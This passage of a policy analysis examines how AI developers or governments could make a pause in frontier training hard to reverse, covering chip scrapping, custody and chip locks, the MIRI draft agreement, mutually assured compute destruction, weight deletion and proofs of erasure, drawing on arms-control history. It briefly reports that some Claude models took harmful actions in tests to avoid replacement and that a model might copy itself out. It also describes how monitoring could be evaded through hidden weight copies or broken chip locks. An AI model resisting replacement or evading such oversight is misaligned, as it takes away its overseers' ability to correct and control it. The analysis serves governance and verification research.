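Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, raises the risk that overcapacity could follow the present shortage. It could come sooner if several developers halted together and cancelled their orders. Chips would then be cheap and plentiful just when they might want to resume. A developer that gives up its place in the queue today may be giving up years of supply, but it cannot rely on the queue to delay its return, because the shortage may have ended by then.

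Chips also need a building with power and cooling. Construction times vary widely in Epoch AI's data. Colossus 2 had no working capacity in late February 2025 and about 280,000 H100 equivalents by mid-October. Google's site at Fort Wayne had none in September 2024, and Epoch AI expects its first 180,000 only in December 2026. Connecting to the electricity grid can take longer than constructing the building. Dominion Energy, the utility serving northern Virginia's data centres, said in 2024 that large new ones might wait up to seven years for a connection. SpaceXAI avoided part of such a wait in Memphis by running gas turbines on site.

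A developer that scraps its chips but keeps the building and its power supply only needs to install new chips to resume training. Giving up the building and power as well could add years to the delay, but only if the developer could not rent a working data centre from someone else.

### How much scrapping reduces the world's capacity

Scrapping chips keeps them from a rival, but a single developer's chips are a small part of the world's stock. Epoch AI put that stock above 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Scrapping 90,000 H100s would have removed about 0.6 percent of the stock.

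Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If the total stock grew at the same rate, chipmakers would have been adding about 38,000 H100 equivalents a day in January 2026, enough to replace the scrapped chips in two and a half days.

Under the same assumption, if governments had destroyed 90 percent of the world's AI chips in January 2026 but left the factories running at their planned pace, the stock would have recovered, by a rough estimate, in a little over eight months. Destroying that many chips would delay development for much longer only if governments also limited production. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than existing ones, because a few factories make nearly all advanced chips.

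For a state acting alone, the chips that others hold matter most. The draft international agreement estimates that if the United States alone halted, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Scrapping American chips would not delay that company, which does not depend on them, but the United States would need longer to respond afterwards. Selling the chips to China could help the company catch up sooner.

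### How states destroyed missiles, bombers and chemical weapons

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them in three years. A protocol set the method for each type. Crews burned or blew up the missile stages, crushed the front sections and cut up the launchers while inspectors from the other side watched. But each country could first remove and keep the nuclear warheads and guidance equipment, which were the most valuable parts.

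The treaty also banned production. For 13 years American inspectors watched the gates of a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched one in Utah. Chip destruction would need similar monitoring of chip factories, because they could quickly replace the chips that governments destroyed.

Under the START I treaty, signed in 1991, the United States cut up B-52 bombers in the Arizona desert with a heavy steel blade dropped from a crane. It left the pieces in the open for about three months so that Russian satellites could photograph them. The later New START treaty let the two countries convert some weapons instead of destroying them, and the United States modified 41 B-52s so that they could no longer carry nuclear arms. Russia objected that it could not confirm this. Rivals would have at least as much reason to doubt a developer that said it had converted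 its training chips to inference, because the chips need not change.

Ukraine used American money to scrap most of the strategic bombers it inherited from the Soviet Union, but in 1999 it agreed to give eleven to Russia to settle part of a gas debt. Russia has since launched missiles at Ukraine from bombers of the two types it received.

Chemical weapons took far longer to destroy. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires states to convert the chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way" into a form unsuitable for weapons. It forbids dumping them in water, burying them or burning them in open pits, and international inspectors monitor the work. States had ten years, with a possible extension of five. Russia finished in 2017. The United States finished in 2023, more than three decades after it began. The American programme cost roughly $40 billion, largely because the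 chemicals were dangerous to handle and people living nearby opposed incineration.

Destroying chips would be simpler. The 90,000 H100s in the example would fill 11,250 standard eight-chip servers, and industrial shredders can break up circuit boards without the special plants that toxic agents require. The work would probably take weeks or months. Showing that the developer had destroyed the right chips and had no others would be harder. It could substitute broken chips for working ones or keep some off its books. Inspectors would have to compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records and test a sample of chips before shredding. Even then, they could not rule out that the developer was renting chips abroad.

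### What the owner pays

AI chips earn money for their owners, unlike chemical weapons, which had become a burden by the end. The draft agreement puts the price of 16 H100s in 2025 at about $500,000, so 90,000 would have cost about $2.8 billion. If the owner spreads this cost evenly over five years and disposes of the chips after two, they are still worth about $1.7 billion on its books. Selling them for half their original price would bring in $1.4 billion and mean writing off $0.3 billion, while shredding them would mean writing off the full $1.7 billion.

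Keeping the chips from a rival would thus cost the owner $1.4 billion in cash. A government that wanted the chips destroyed could pay the owner that sum, much as the United States paid to dismantle Soviet weapons. In a shortage, used chips might sell for more than half price, which would make shredding them more expensive.

For a developer that rents, the main cost is its contracts. Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion in future spending commitments in a filing of 2 November 2026, mostly for computing and infrastructure, as Nolan reports. Eight days later the company raised the figure to $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The $70.7 billion is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter.

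Halting would not release Anthropic from most of these commitments. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) puts the part subject to conditions or termination rights at $213.8 billion, less than a quarter of the total. Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, although payment is due only as they deliver it. According to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, Anthropic must pay Google the difference if it spends less than it promised, and neither side can cancel the leases arranged with the chip designer Broadcom unless the other defaults.

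Under these terms, a developer that stops training must keep paying for its capacity, but it also keeps the right to use that capacity and can resume whenever it likes. To make resuming take longer, it would have to persuade its suppliers to release it from the contracts or find someone to take them over.

How much revenue a developer loses depends on which chips it gives up. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned a little over two dollars for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026. If Anthropic gave up only research capacity, it could keep serving its existing models and save any computing payments it could get out of. But its models would fall behind. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave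 with little or no notice, so revenue could drop long before the remaining computing payments ended.

A developer that halts alone during the current chip shortage might get out of its contracts fairly cheaply, because its suppliers could rent the same chips to someone else, very possibly a rival. If all the leading developers halted together, no rival would gain, but few customers would want the chips, so the suppliers would have good reason to hold each developer to its contract.

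## Can a third party hold the chips so that the owner cannot simply take them back?

A developer or state can keep its training chips but make them harder for itself to use by placing them in custody, which means giving someone else control over them. Custody is usually cheaper than scrapping the chips, because they can often go on earning money. The owner may try to take them back, and how hard that is depends mainly on where the chips are and whether they work without the custodian's help. No developer or state is publicly known to have placed training chips in custody to restrain itself, so the evidence comes from nuclear programmes and proposals.

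| Form of custody | What the custodian holds | What the owner must do to retake control | When others would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips switched off under seal at the owner's site | Seals and cameras | Cut the seals and restore power | At once if the cameras transmit live, otherwise at the next visit |
| Monitored data centre with resident inspectors | Access to the site and its records | Expel or deceive the inspectors and undo any limits on the network | At once after an expulsion, perhaps much later after a deception |
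| Chips that need outside permission to run | Codes without which the chips stop | Break the lock or replace the chips | When monitoring reveals forbidden work |
| Chips moved to another jurisdiction | The chips, or the power to seize them | Persuade or defeat the host, or buy new chips | At once |

None of these arrangements delays an owner that can rent enough chips elsewhere. The main proposals therefore cover nearly all large clusters in the participating countries, not just one company's.

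### How North Korea ended a freeze in 19 days

In the simplest form of custody, the owner switches the chips off and the custodian seals the racks and installs cameras. The owner keeps the hardware, the building and the staff, so it can resume by cutting the seals, restoring power and testing the machines, which might take days or weeks for a large cluster. Iran stored centrifuges in much the same way under the 2015 nuclear deal.

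North Korea's plutonium programme was under this kind of custody for eight years. In October 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze a small reactor, a reprocessing plant and related facilities, mostly at Yongbyon, in return for new power reactors and fuel oil. IAEA inspectors stayed there to verify the freeze. In late 2002 the United States said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, and the consortium supplying the oil stopped deliveries.

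North Korea announced on 12 December that it was lifting the freeze, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. About ten days later it began cutting seals and disabling cameras. By 26 December it had moved around 1,000 fresh fuel rods to the reactor, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Moves Fuel to Reopened Reactor* (2002). The next day it ordered the inspectors out, and they were due to leave on 31 December, 19 days after the announcement.

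The inspectors watched much of this happen. One IAEA official recalled that the North Koreans covered the surveillance cameras and pointed them at the wall. Other governments therefore knew of the breach at once, but they did little in response. The IAEA's board referred the matter to the UN Security Council in February 2003, and in April the Council expressed "concern". North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006. It let inspectors seal its facilities again in 2007, had them remove the seals from the reprocessing plant in 2008 and ended all cooperation in 2009.

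The freeze kept the declared plants idle as long as both sides saw some benefit in the bargain, but the seals could not stop North Korea from restarting them once it saw none.

Chips would lose more value under seal than a reactor does. An owner that unsealed its chips after eight years would get back hardware several generations old.

### The chip provisions of the MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would let most chips keep running while resident inspectors monitor them. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster of more than 16 H100 equivalents on its territory, register it and place it in a declared facility. The definition of a cluster also takes into account memory and the speed of the links between machines, so an owner could not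 avoid the rule by spreading a cluster over several rooms or buildings.

Governments would not have to take ownership of the chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Each country would update its chip register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, which would make it harder to report working chips as scrap.

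A new inspection agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would coordinate the monitoring. An Executive Council, at first made up only of the United States and China, would sit above it. The council could act only by consensus, and either member could veto the agency's decisions.

What an owner may do with its chips depends mostly on the size of the training run:

- Below 10²² FLOP, it could train without telling anyone.
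- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, it would have to submit its code and data, use only approved techniques, and obtain written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, it could not train at all, unless the agency made an exception for something like medical technology or self-driving cars.

Owners could keep running existing models for customers, but could not give those models more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. According to the draft, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. The two-year estimate is shorter than the five years estimated earlier because the draft assumes higher utilisation and less precise arithmetic, which the chips perform faster.

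A government that wanted to retake control would expel the inspectors, disconnect the monitoring equipment and start a large training run. In one respect this would be easier than unsealing idle chips, because the machines are already powered and working. The draft would let the agency restrict the links between chips, so that the owner would have to rebuild the network before training, as it would if it had broken up a training cluster to use for inference.

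Other countries might not have long to react. On the assumptions used earlier, 100,000 H100s would pass the draft's upper limit in seven hours, though they would need months for a training run the size of Grok 4's. A million H100s would finish that run in about two weeks. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft's dispute procedure gives a country accused of a violation five days to answer the first inquiry.

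The draft also envisions a remote switch that would let the Executive Council disable chips whose use nobody can verify. But if the council acts only by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block the shutdown of its own chips. The other country would then have to resort to sanctions or, in an emergency, the targeted cyber and military action that the draft permits.

The authors acknowledge that their approach leaves a short breakout time. If governments instead dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The authors still prefer monitoring because it preserves the benefits of existing AI, and they are optimistic that inspections backed by political will would be enough. North Korea's case supports their confidence that inspectors would detect a violation more than their confidence that governments would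 respond effectively.

### Which monitoring tools exist

Governments could start by locating chips with methods already in use. Data centres with more than 100,000 H100 equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and MIRI thinks intelligence agencies could probably find sites a tenth as large. It is unsure about clusters of 1,000 chips and expects those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. For small clusters, governments would have to rely on sales records, compulsory reporting and whistleblowers.

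Resident inspection is also an established practice. The American nuclear regulator stations two inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and the IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals in place around the world. These methods can show that a chip is present and switched off, but it is harder to find out what a running chip is doing.

Measurements of power, heat and network traffic give some clues about what the chips are doing. Inspectors could also ask the owner to declare its workloads, then rerun a sample to see whether the results match. The draft describes research on such verification as "nascent" and would rely on inspectors with continuous physical access until better tools exist. If even those inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

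The draft's tools are better at detecting the training of a new model than dangerous uses of an existing one. In August 2025 the draft treated this as acceptable because the models of the time did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves, which is harder to assume now.

Controls built into the chips would take the longest to develop. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated in 2024 that it would take two to five years to develop controls that could withstand a capable state trying to defeat them in secret. Less secure versions might be ready within months. MIRI saw no significant progress over the following year, so it applied the same two to five years from late 2025. It optimistically estimated that retrofitting existing chips would take another one to two years. Together, these estimates put secure remote control over today's chips three to seven years away from late 2025.

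Plan A, the scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, relies on many of the same tools. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's authors themselves assess core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Yet the scenario has monitoring in place worldwide within about three years.

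### Chips that stop working without a code

A lock inside each chip would let a custodian control the chip without being in the building. The custodian would use a secret key to issue codes, and each chip would stop after a set period unless it had received a new code. To end the custody, the owner would have to tamper with the chips, steal the key or buy other chips.

The longer each code lasts, the more computing the owner can do after breaking the agreement. Suppose the owner of 100,000 H100s receives codes that last 30 days and breaks the agreement just after a new set arrives. Before the chips stop, it can perform about 10²⁶ operations, a fifth of what Grok 4's training took. Even with codes that last one day, it can exceed the draft agreement's upper limit more than threefold. Codes that expired every few hours would stop it sooner, but a broken connection or a diplomatic quarrel could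 then shut down every hospital and business that depends on those chips.

The owner would also hold the chips and could spend years looking for a weakness. If it found one, it could keep requesting codes as usual, and the custodian might not notice. Researchers at MIRI think chips built with current technology probably have flaws that owners could exploit. Codes would therefore have to supplement inspection, at least until engineers had tested the locks against determined attack.

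### Moving equipment abroad, as Libya did

To get back chips held in another country, an owner needs the host's consent or enough force to overcome the host, not just the means to cut a seal or break a lock. An owner with neither consent nor force must buy or rent other chips, as it would after selling its own.

When Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme, it let the United States take equipment and material out of the country. Libya announced the decision in December 2003 after secret talks with the United States and Britain. Experts from the two countries and the IAEA then spent two weeks in Libya arranging an airlift, Voice of America reported. In late January 2004 an American military aircraft carried about 55,000 pounds (25 tonnes) of material to Tennessee, including centrifuge parts, uranium gas for enrichment and missile guidance systems, according to UPI (2004). This was less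 than 5 percent by weight of what American teams were removing, but it included some of the most sensitive items. Much of the cargo was still in storage there, at Oak Ridge, a decade later, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2014).

Unlike North Korea, Libya could not have resumed its nuclear program by expelling inspectors. But its program was also much less developed. Libya owned complete centrifuges and thousands of components but had no working enrichment plant, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says Libya Implementing WMD Pledge*. It had bought much of its equipment on a black market that its disclosures helped to expose, so it would have had trouble buying more. An AI developer, by contrast, has years of experience using its chips and could replace them openly unless suppliers refused to deal with it.

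Moving chips is physically feasible. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so 90,000 H100s would weigh roughly 1,500 tonnes, about 60 times the first Libyan cargo. Finding a building with enough power at the destination is harder. An owner that wanted its chips to stay in use would do better to place new ones abroad from the start, as Plan A proposes.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

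Plan A would let the United States and China keep building data centres during a slowdown, on condition that each could destroy the other's new chips if the deal collapsed. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, explains the reasoning in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Suppose that when the deal begins in 2029, the leading companies are a year away from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. They stop, but the world keeps adding chips, so if the deal fails in 2033 they might need only a month. If computing capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, as it has recently, the world will have 39 times as much by 2033. A large drop in the time needed is therefore plausible, though nobody knows how closely the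 pace of research would follow the number of chips.

Mutually assured compute destruction is meant to stop resumption from becoming faster while the deal lasts. Destroying everything built after the deal began would return both countries to roughly the capacity they had at the start, so it would not make resumption slower than it was on the day of signing.

One proposal combines two methods, though either could be used alone. Under the first, new American chips would need codes from China to keep running, and new Chinese chips would need codes from the United States. Under the second, each country would build its new data centres near the other's border, the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, each side could easily seize the other's sites, and the staff would presumably wreck the chips first to prevent their capture. Kokotajlo thinks this is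 less likely to start a world war than missile strikes on data centres near Washington.

The plan depends on each government believing that the other would destroy its chips. If the United States destroyed China's chips, China could retaliate, and both economies would suffer, more so each year as they came to depend on AI. The interviewer relays an argument from the researcher Tom Davidson that a country might therefore break the deal, betting that its rival would rather keep its own chips than punish the breach. Kokotajlo answers that destruction should be so damaging that governments use it only against something worse. He concedes that the United States might one day proceed to superintelligence while everyone else hoped for the best, but he thinks even this would be better than the present race, because the world would have had several more years to prepare.

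Governments would also find it hard to agree on when the danger was great enough. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, argues that while radar can detect a missile launch, experts would have to judge whether a training run threatens the world, and they often disagree. It adds that a country less dependent on AI could gain from destroying everyone's chips, whatever its rival had done. It also finds no procedure in Plan A for settling disputes before they reach the point of destroying chips. In one episode of the scenario, the two presidents threaten and yell at each other until they agree to ban a new training method. In reply, Kokotajlo invites critics to propose a better procedure and says that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the status quo.

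Friedman doubts that exposed data centres would keep the peace. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive a first strike, whereas these sites would be valuable and nearly defenceless. In a crisis or false alarm, each government might rush to seize the other's chips before it lost its own. This objection applies mainly to the sites abroad, because a government that withheld codes would not have to send soldiers. If the lock only disabled the chips, the government could also restore them later, which would reduce the harm from a mistake but make the threatened loss less permanent.

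As hosts, Canada and Mongolia would have their own interests, and they could seize or switch off the data centres on their soil, which would give them leverage over both powers. Kokotajlo expects several countries to welcome the role of host and would let negotiators choose among them.

Davidson's alternative is to stop building data centres but let software improve. If the deal failed, companies would need time to build the chips. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable variant but objects that governments can destroy chips, while nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also wants spare computing capacity so that developers can use safer methods that need more of it. Davidson's way of slowing a later restart has the advantage of not depending on any government's willingness to wreck its rival's economy and its own. But better algorithms would also let developers do more with the chips they already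 have.

### What custody costs

Keeping chips idle is expensive. On the five-year schedule used earlier, 90,000 H100s lose about $560 million in value for each year under seal, not counting lost income. A 100-megawatt data centre could power most of those chips, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening one in America a year late costs more than $500 million over the centre's lifetime.

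Inspecting working chips appears far cheaper. According to 80,000 Hours, Plan A's verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion at first and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. These figures are rough because much of the equipment does not exist yet, and they do not account for what inspectors might learn.

The MIRI draft would give inspectors supervised access to all the code and data for monitored training runs, and its agency could ask for checkpoints. Inspectors could not take storage devices away, but they could remember what they had read. Training methods are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and leaking them would also shorten resumption time for everyone who learned them. Plan A openly accepts this risk, because it would have companies publish their training methods so that outsiders can check them for danger.

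Military data centres are a harder case. The draft would allow lighter physical access and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites, and it acknowledges that other countries might see this as unfair. These sites would also be an obvious place to hide a forbidden project. Inspection could also expose private customers. The critical essay on Plan A warns that governments could read nearly everything people ask AI systems, because the promised privacy rules lack enforcement comparable to that of the chip controls. Kokotajlo replies that most rival plans would be worse for privacy, and that Plan A could exempt far more customer use from storage.

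Owners would lose flexibility as well. Under the MIRI draft, a company could not quickly move chips to a cheaper site, try an unapproved technique in a medium-sized run, or change such a run midway except through small adjustments agreed in advance.

Custody also gives the custodian power that it could use for other purposes. Under the draft, an American or Chinese inspector could block a medium-sized training run in Brazil or France. Under Plan A, either great power could threaten the other's economy during an unrelated dispute over trade or Taiwan. A company acting alone could avoid depending on a foreign rival by choosing its own government as custodian, but that government might hand back control as soon as it wanted the company to resume.

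## What does deleting the weights of a frontier model achieve?

A developer or state could keep its chips but delete the weights of a frontier model, including every checkpoint. It would then have to train the model again to get it back. For a developer that still has its chips, code and staff, that would take some months and perhaps a billion dollars. The delay shrinks as training methods improve, and other governments could not be sure that the developer had deleted every copy.

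### What a developer would have to delete

The weights of a frontier model exist in many places. Besides the final version, a developer has checkpoints from the training run, the pre-trained model that it refined into the final one, versions adapted for particular products, and backups. Cloud companies that run the model for customers have copies too. For example, deleting a Claude model might require Amazon, Google and Microsoft to cooperate, because Anthropic gets computing from all three.

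A distilled model keeps part of the original's abilities after the original is deleted. The developer could also train a new model later on saved outputs. Some of this material is held by others, and the developer can't delete it. For example, the 13 million exchanges that MiniMax extracted from Claude models would remain whatever Anthropic deleted.

| What survives | What the developer still has to do |
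|---|---|
| The final weights | Load them onto chips |
| A late checkpoint | Finish the training run |
| The pre-trained model | Repeat post-training |
| A distilled model or saved outputs | Train a new model on the outputs, which would probably be weaker than the original |
| Code, data, training recipes and staff | Repeat the whole training run |
| Only published research and open-weight models | Rediscover the methods and collect the data, then train |

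A single overlooked copy of the final weights would make the rest of the deletion pointless. Encryption can reduce that risk. If every stored copy is encrypted with the same key, the developer can make them all unreadable by destroying the key, including forgotten backups. Destroying the key does not affect copies that have already been decrypted, and chips normally need decrypted weights to run the model.

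### How long it takes to train the model again

Denain and Wu calculate the cost of a training run with this formula:

*cost = training compute ÷ (top speed of a chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price of a chip-hour*

A training run of Grok 4's size would take 100,000 H100s just under six months at a third of their top speed, or about 420 million chip-hours. Denain and Wu assume that a closely related chip rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, which puts the cost between about $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion. At 15 percent of top speed, the low end of Denain and Wu's range for pre-training, the time and cost would both more than double. Reinforcement learning uses chips even less efficiently.

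Published estimates are similar. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's figures up to July 2026, in which the most expensive training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. These figures count only energy and hardware wear, so they should be lower than the cost of renting the hardware. Epoch AI earlier projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

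Repeating a training run is much cheaper than developing a model for the first time, because the developer keeps what it learned from its experiments. In Epoch AI's older breakdown, research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing a model, and the developer would not have to pay for most of that work again.

The delay also shrinks the longer the halt lasts. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the six-month run would take about 58 days on the same chips after one year and 19 days after two. Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At sixtyfold, the run would take three days after one year.

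Deletion would also slow the developer's work on a replacement, which partly offsets the first effect. AI models speed up AI research, and the developer would no longer have its best one. The size of the slowdown depends on whether it could use an older model of its own or subscribe to a rival's.

### The argument for destroying the strongest models

The September 2026 essay that set a breakout-time target for an AI pause proposes destroying the most capable existing models. Its author's gut instinct is that these should include at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. The author doesn't think GPT-6 can improve itself without human help, but expects it to drastically speed up the development of AI that can. A pause that left GPT-6 in use would therefore have less room for error.

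Customers use these models over the internet and never receive the weights. A few companies could therefore eliminate the models by deleting the weights, at least if nobody has stolen a copy. Competitors that rely on distillation, as several in China do, would then no longer have the strongest models to learn from.

But deletion cannot set anyone back further than the best open-weight model, because thousands of people may already have downloaded it. The essay puts the best open-weight models six to eight months behind the leading closed ones. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, scored about as well on cyber capabilities as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

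If all the leading developers deleted their newest models, the frontier would fall back by roughly half a year. They might regain that progress faster than they first made it, since they know the methods and could start from an open-weight model instead of repeating all of pre-training. If only one developer deleted its models, it could also train replacements on the outputs of its rivals' models (distillation). Deletion would cause a lasting delay only if governments also stopped developers from training replacements.

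### Why other states could not confirm that every copy is gone

Barnett considers what would happen if a government deleted a dangerous model and wanted its rivals to believe it had done so. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk drive. A network link of 400 gigabits a second, a standard speed in AI data centres, can copy that much in 20 seconds.

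Ordinary training makes hidden copies of the weights harder to rule out. Developers train a frontier model on many chips at once, with instances of the weights spread across many machines, and save many checkpoints along the way. Any of these could be the source of a hidden copy. Even tamper-proof logs of the whole run would not rule one out, because someone could reconstruct the weights from physical traces, such as a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. The developer could do this more easily than an outside spy because the machines are in its own buildings.

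Barnett concludes that verifying the deletion of model weights is an unsolved problem. A government might delete every copy and still be unable to prove it. Deletion would therefore do little to reassure its rivals, who would have to plan as if a copy existed and might keep copies of their own.

This is a serious problem for any agreement to destroy the strongest models. Barnett thinks governments should prevent the training of dangerous models, because controlling them afterwards is much harder. If a developer trains one anyway, governments should at least monitor what the developer runs on its chips and watch for attempts to smuggle the weights out. Because a trained model needs few chips to run, inspectors would also have to watch clusters far too small for frontier training. Even this monitoring might fail if someone had copied the weights before it began.

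### What a proof of erasure would establish

A proof of secure erasure is a method for showing that one machine has wiped its memory. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) develops versions of it for cheap internet-connected devices that may carry malware. In the simplest version, a verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its memory, which overwrites the existing contents. The verifier then requests blocks of that data from randomly chosen positions and times the answers. A device that had kept anything else in memory would be missing some of the blocks.

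The obvious way for a device to cheat is to have another machine store the random data and answer the questions. Earlier software-based methods therefore required cutting the device off from outside communication, for example with a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Bursuc and colleagues proved that a strict time limit can be enough if the other machine is too far away to answer in time. In another version of their method, the verifier sends less data: a short seed, from which the device calculates the data it must store through a long series of steps. A device that had not stored all of it could not redo the missing steps in time.

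Random questions quickly reveal large omissions. Suppose an owner hides a one-terabyte model on a 15-terabyte drive and fills the rest honestly. Each question has a one in 15 chance of falling on the hidden part, so after 100 questions the owner would have about one chance in a thousand of escaping detection.

samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, a report on tests by the engineering firm Amodo Design, applies the seed method to AI hardware. The firm measured wiping speeds on Nvidia H200 chips and used them to estimate times for a tray of newer GB200 chips. Wiping the tray's working memory would take about 43 minutes. Including 15 terabytes of disk storage could take more than 24 hours, because disks write slowly once their fast cache is full.

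The owner would also have to wipe all connected machines at the same time, because otherwise it could move the weights from one machine to another ahead of the wipe. Network switches have memory too. Some memory cannot be wiped because it holds the software doing the wiping. samdorey expects this to be less than a gigabyte, far too little for a frontier model. But if every tray had nearly a gigabyte of unchecked memory, a thousand or so trays could in principle hide a complete model.

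If these problems were solved, a proof would show that certain machines contained only the verifier's data at a certain time. It could not rule out other copies of the weights, such as on a drive in a safe, at a cloud partner or in a stolen file abroad. It is also not meant to rule out forensic recovery, which Bursuc and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

Proofs of erasure would be most useful for models trained under inspection from the start, because inspectors would know which machines had ever held the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could help by occasionally recording a snapshot of the weights in their memory. It rates the feasibility of this as medium and gives a timeline of one to five years. A chip could store only a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the weights without revealing them, or it could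 send the weights themselves to outside storage. A hash suits this purpose better because outside storage would create another copy to delete. Today's frontier models have no such inspection history, and records started now cannot show which machines held their weights earlier.

### Deletion orders from the Federal Trade Commission

American regulators have already made companies delete models, though not to slow AI development. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the photo storage company Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The FTC ordered Everalbum to delete the photos and any face recognition models it had developed with them, and to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

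A year later WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The government alleged that the company had collected children's data without their parents' permission. WW agreed to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay a $1.5 million penalty.

These orders were meant to stop companies from profiting from data they should not have had, but the companies could train new models on lawful data at any time. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, said it had already released a new face recognition model that used none of the app's photos. Deleting weights would not make a developer's restraint last if the developer could replace the model that quickly.

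The cases show that a government can order deletion and make false statements about it a crime. The threat of prosecution would probably deter many executives from keeping a secret copy, but it would not reassure a foreign government that suspected the regulator was complicit.

### Anthropic's promises to delete and to preserve

Anthropic once named deletion as a last resort. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 2025, set out what the company would do if a model needed stronger protection against theft than it could provide. Anthropic would first try interim measures, such as storing the weights on an isolated network. If these were not good enough, the policy said, "we will delete model weights". The company expected to do this only rarely.

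The same policy barred Anthropic from training an equally capable model until its security was good enough. Without that rule, the company could have deleted a model and begun training its replacement the next day. The clause was about theft, but a developer would also need both deletion and a training ban to make a halt last.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) no longer contains the deletion clause. It explains the rewrite as a whole by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) does not list the clause's return among the changes in versions 3.2 and 3.3.

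Meanwhile the company had made a contrary promise. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, announced in November 2025, covers all models it releases to the public and all future models it uses significantly inside the company. Anthropic will keep their weights for at least as long as the company exists. It gives four reasons:

- In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other recourse.
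- Some users value particular older models.
- Researchers still have much to learn from past models.
- Models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences, which Anthropic calls the most speculative of the four.

Anthropic adds that keeping the weights ensures it is not "irreversibly closing any doors". A developer that deletes weights to make a restart harder wants the loss to be irreversible. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read writer on AI, praised Anthropic's pledge as going beyond anything other AI companies had done.

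Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, argues that Anthropic should not have committed to preserving its models' weights. Developers often discover new abilities in a model months after its release. If a model turned out to be very good at designing biological weapons, thieves might steal the stored weights, or the model might copy itself to outside computers. Haggstrom thinks deletion might then be the only responsible choice. He also rejects preserving models as a way to keep them from misbehaving, because he thinks a company should never deploy a model it has to appease.

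One reader of Haggstrom's essay suggested moving a dangerous model to an offline, high-security site, where researchers could learn why it was dangerous, and deleting it after a fixed period. But until the deadline, the developer could bring the model back within days, so the arrangement would not delay a restart much unless an outsider controlled the site.

### What South Africa destroyed and what it kept

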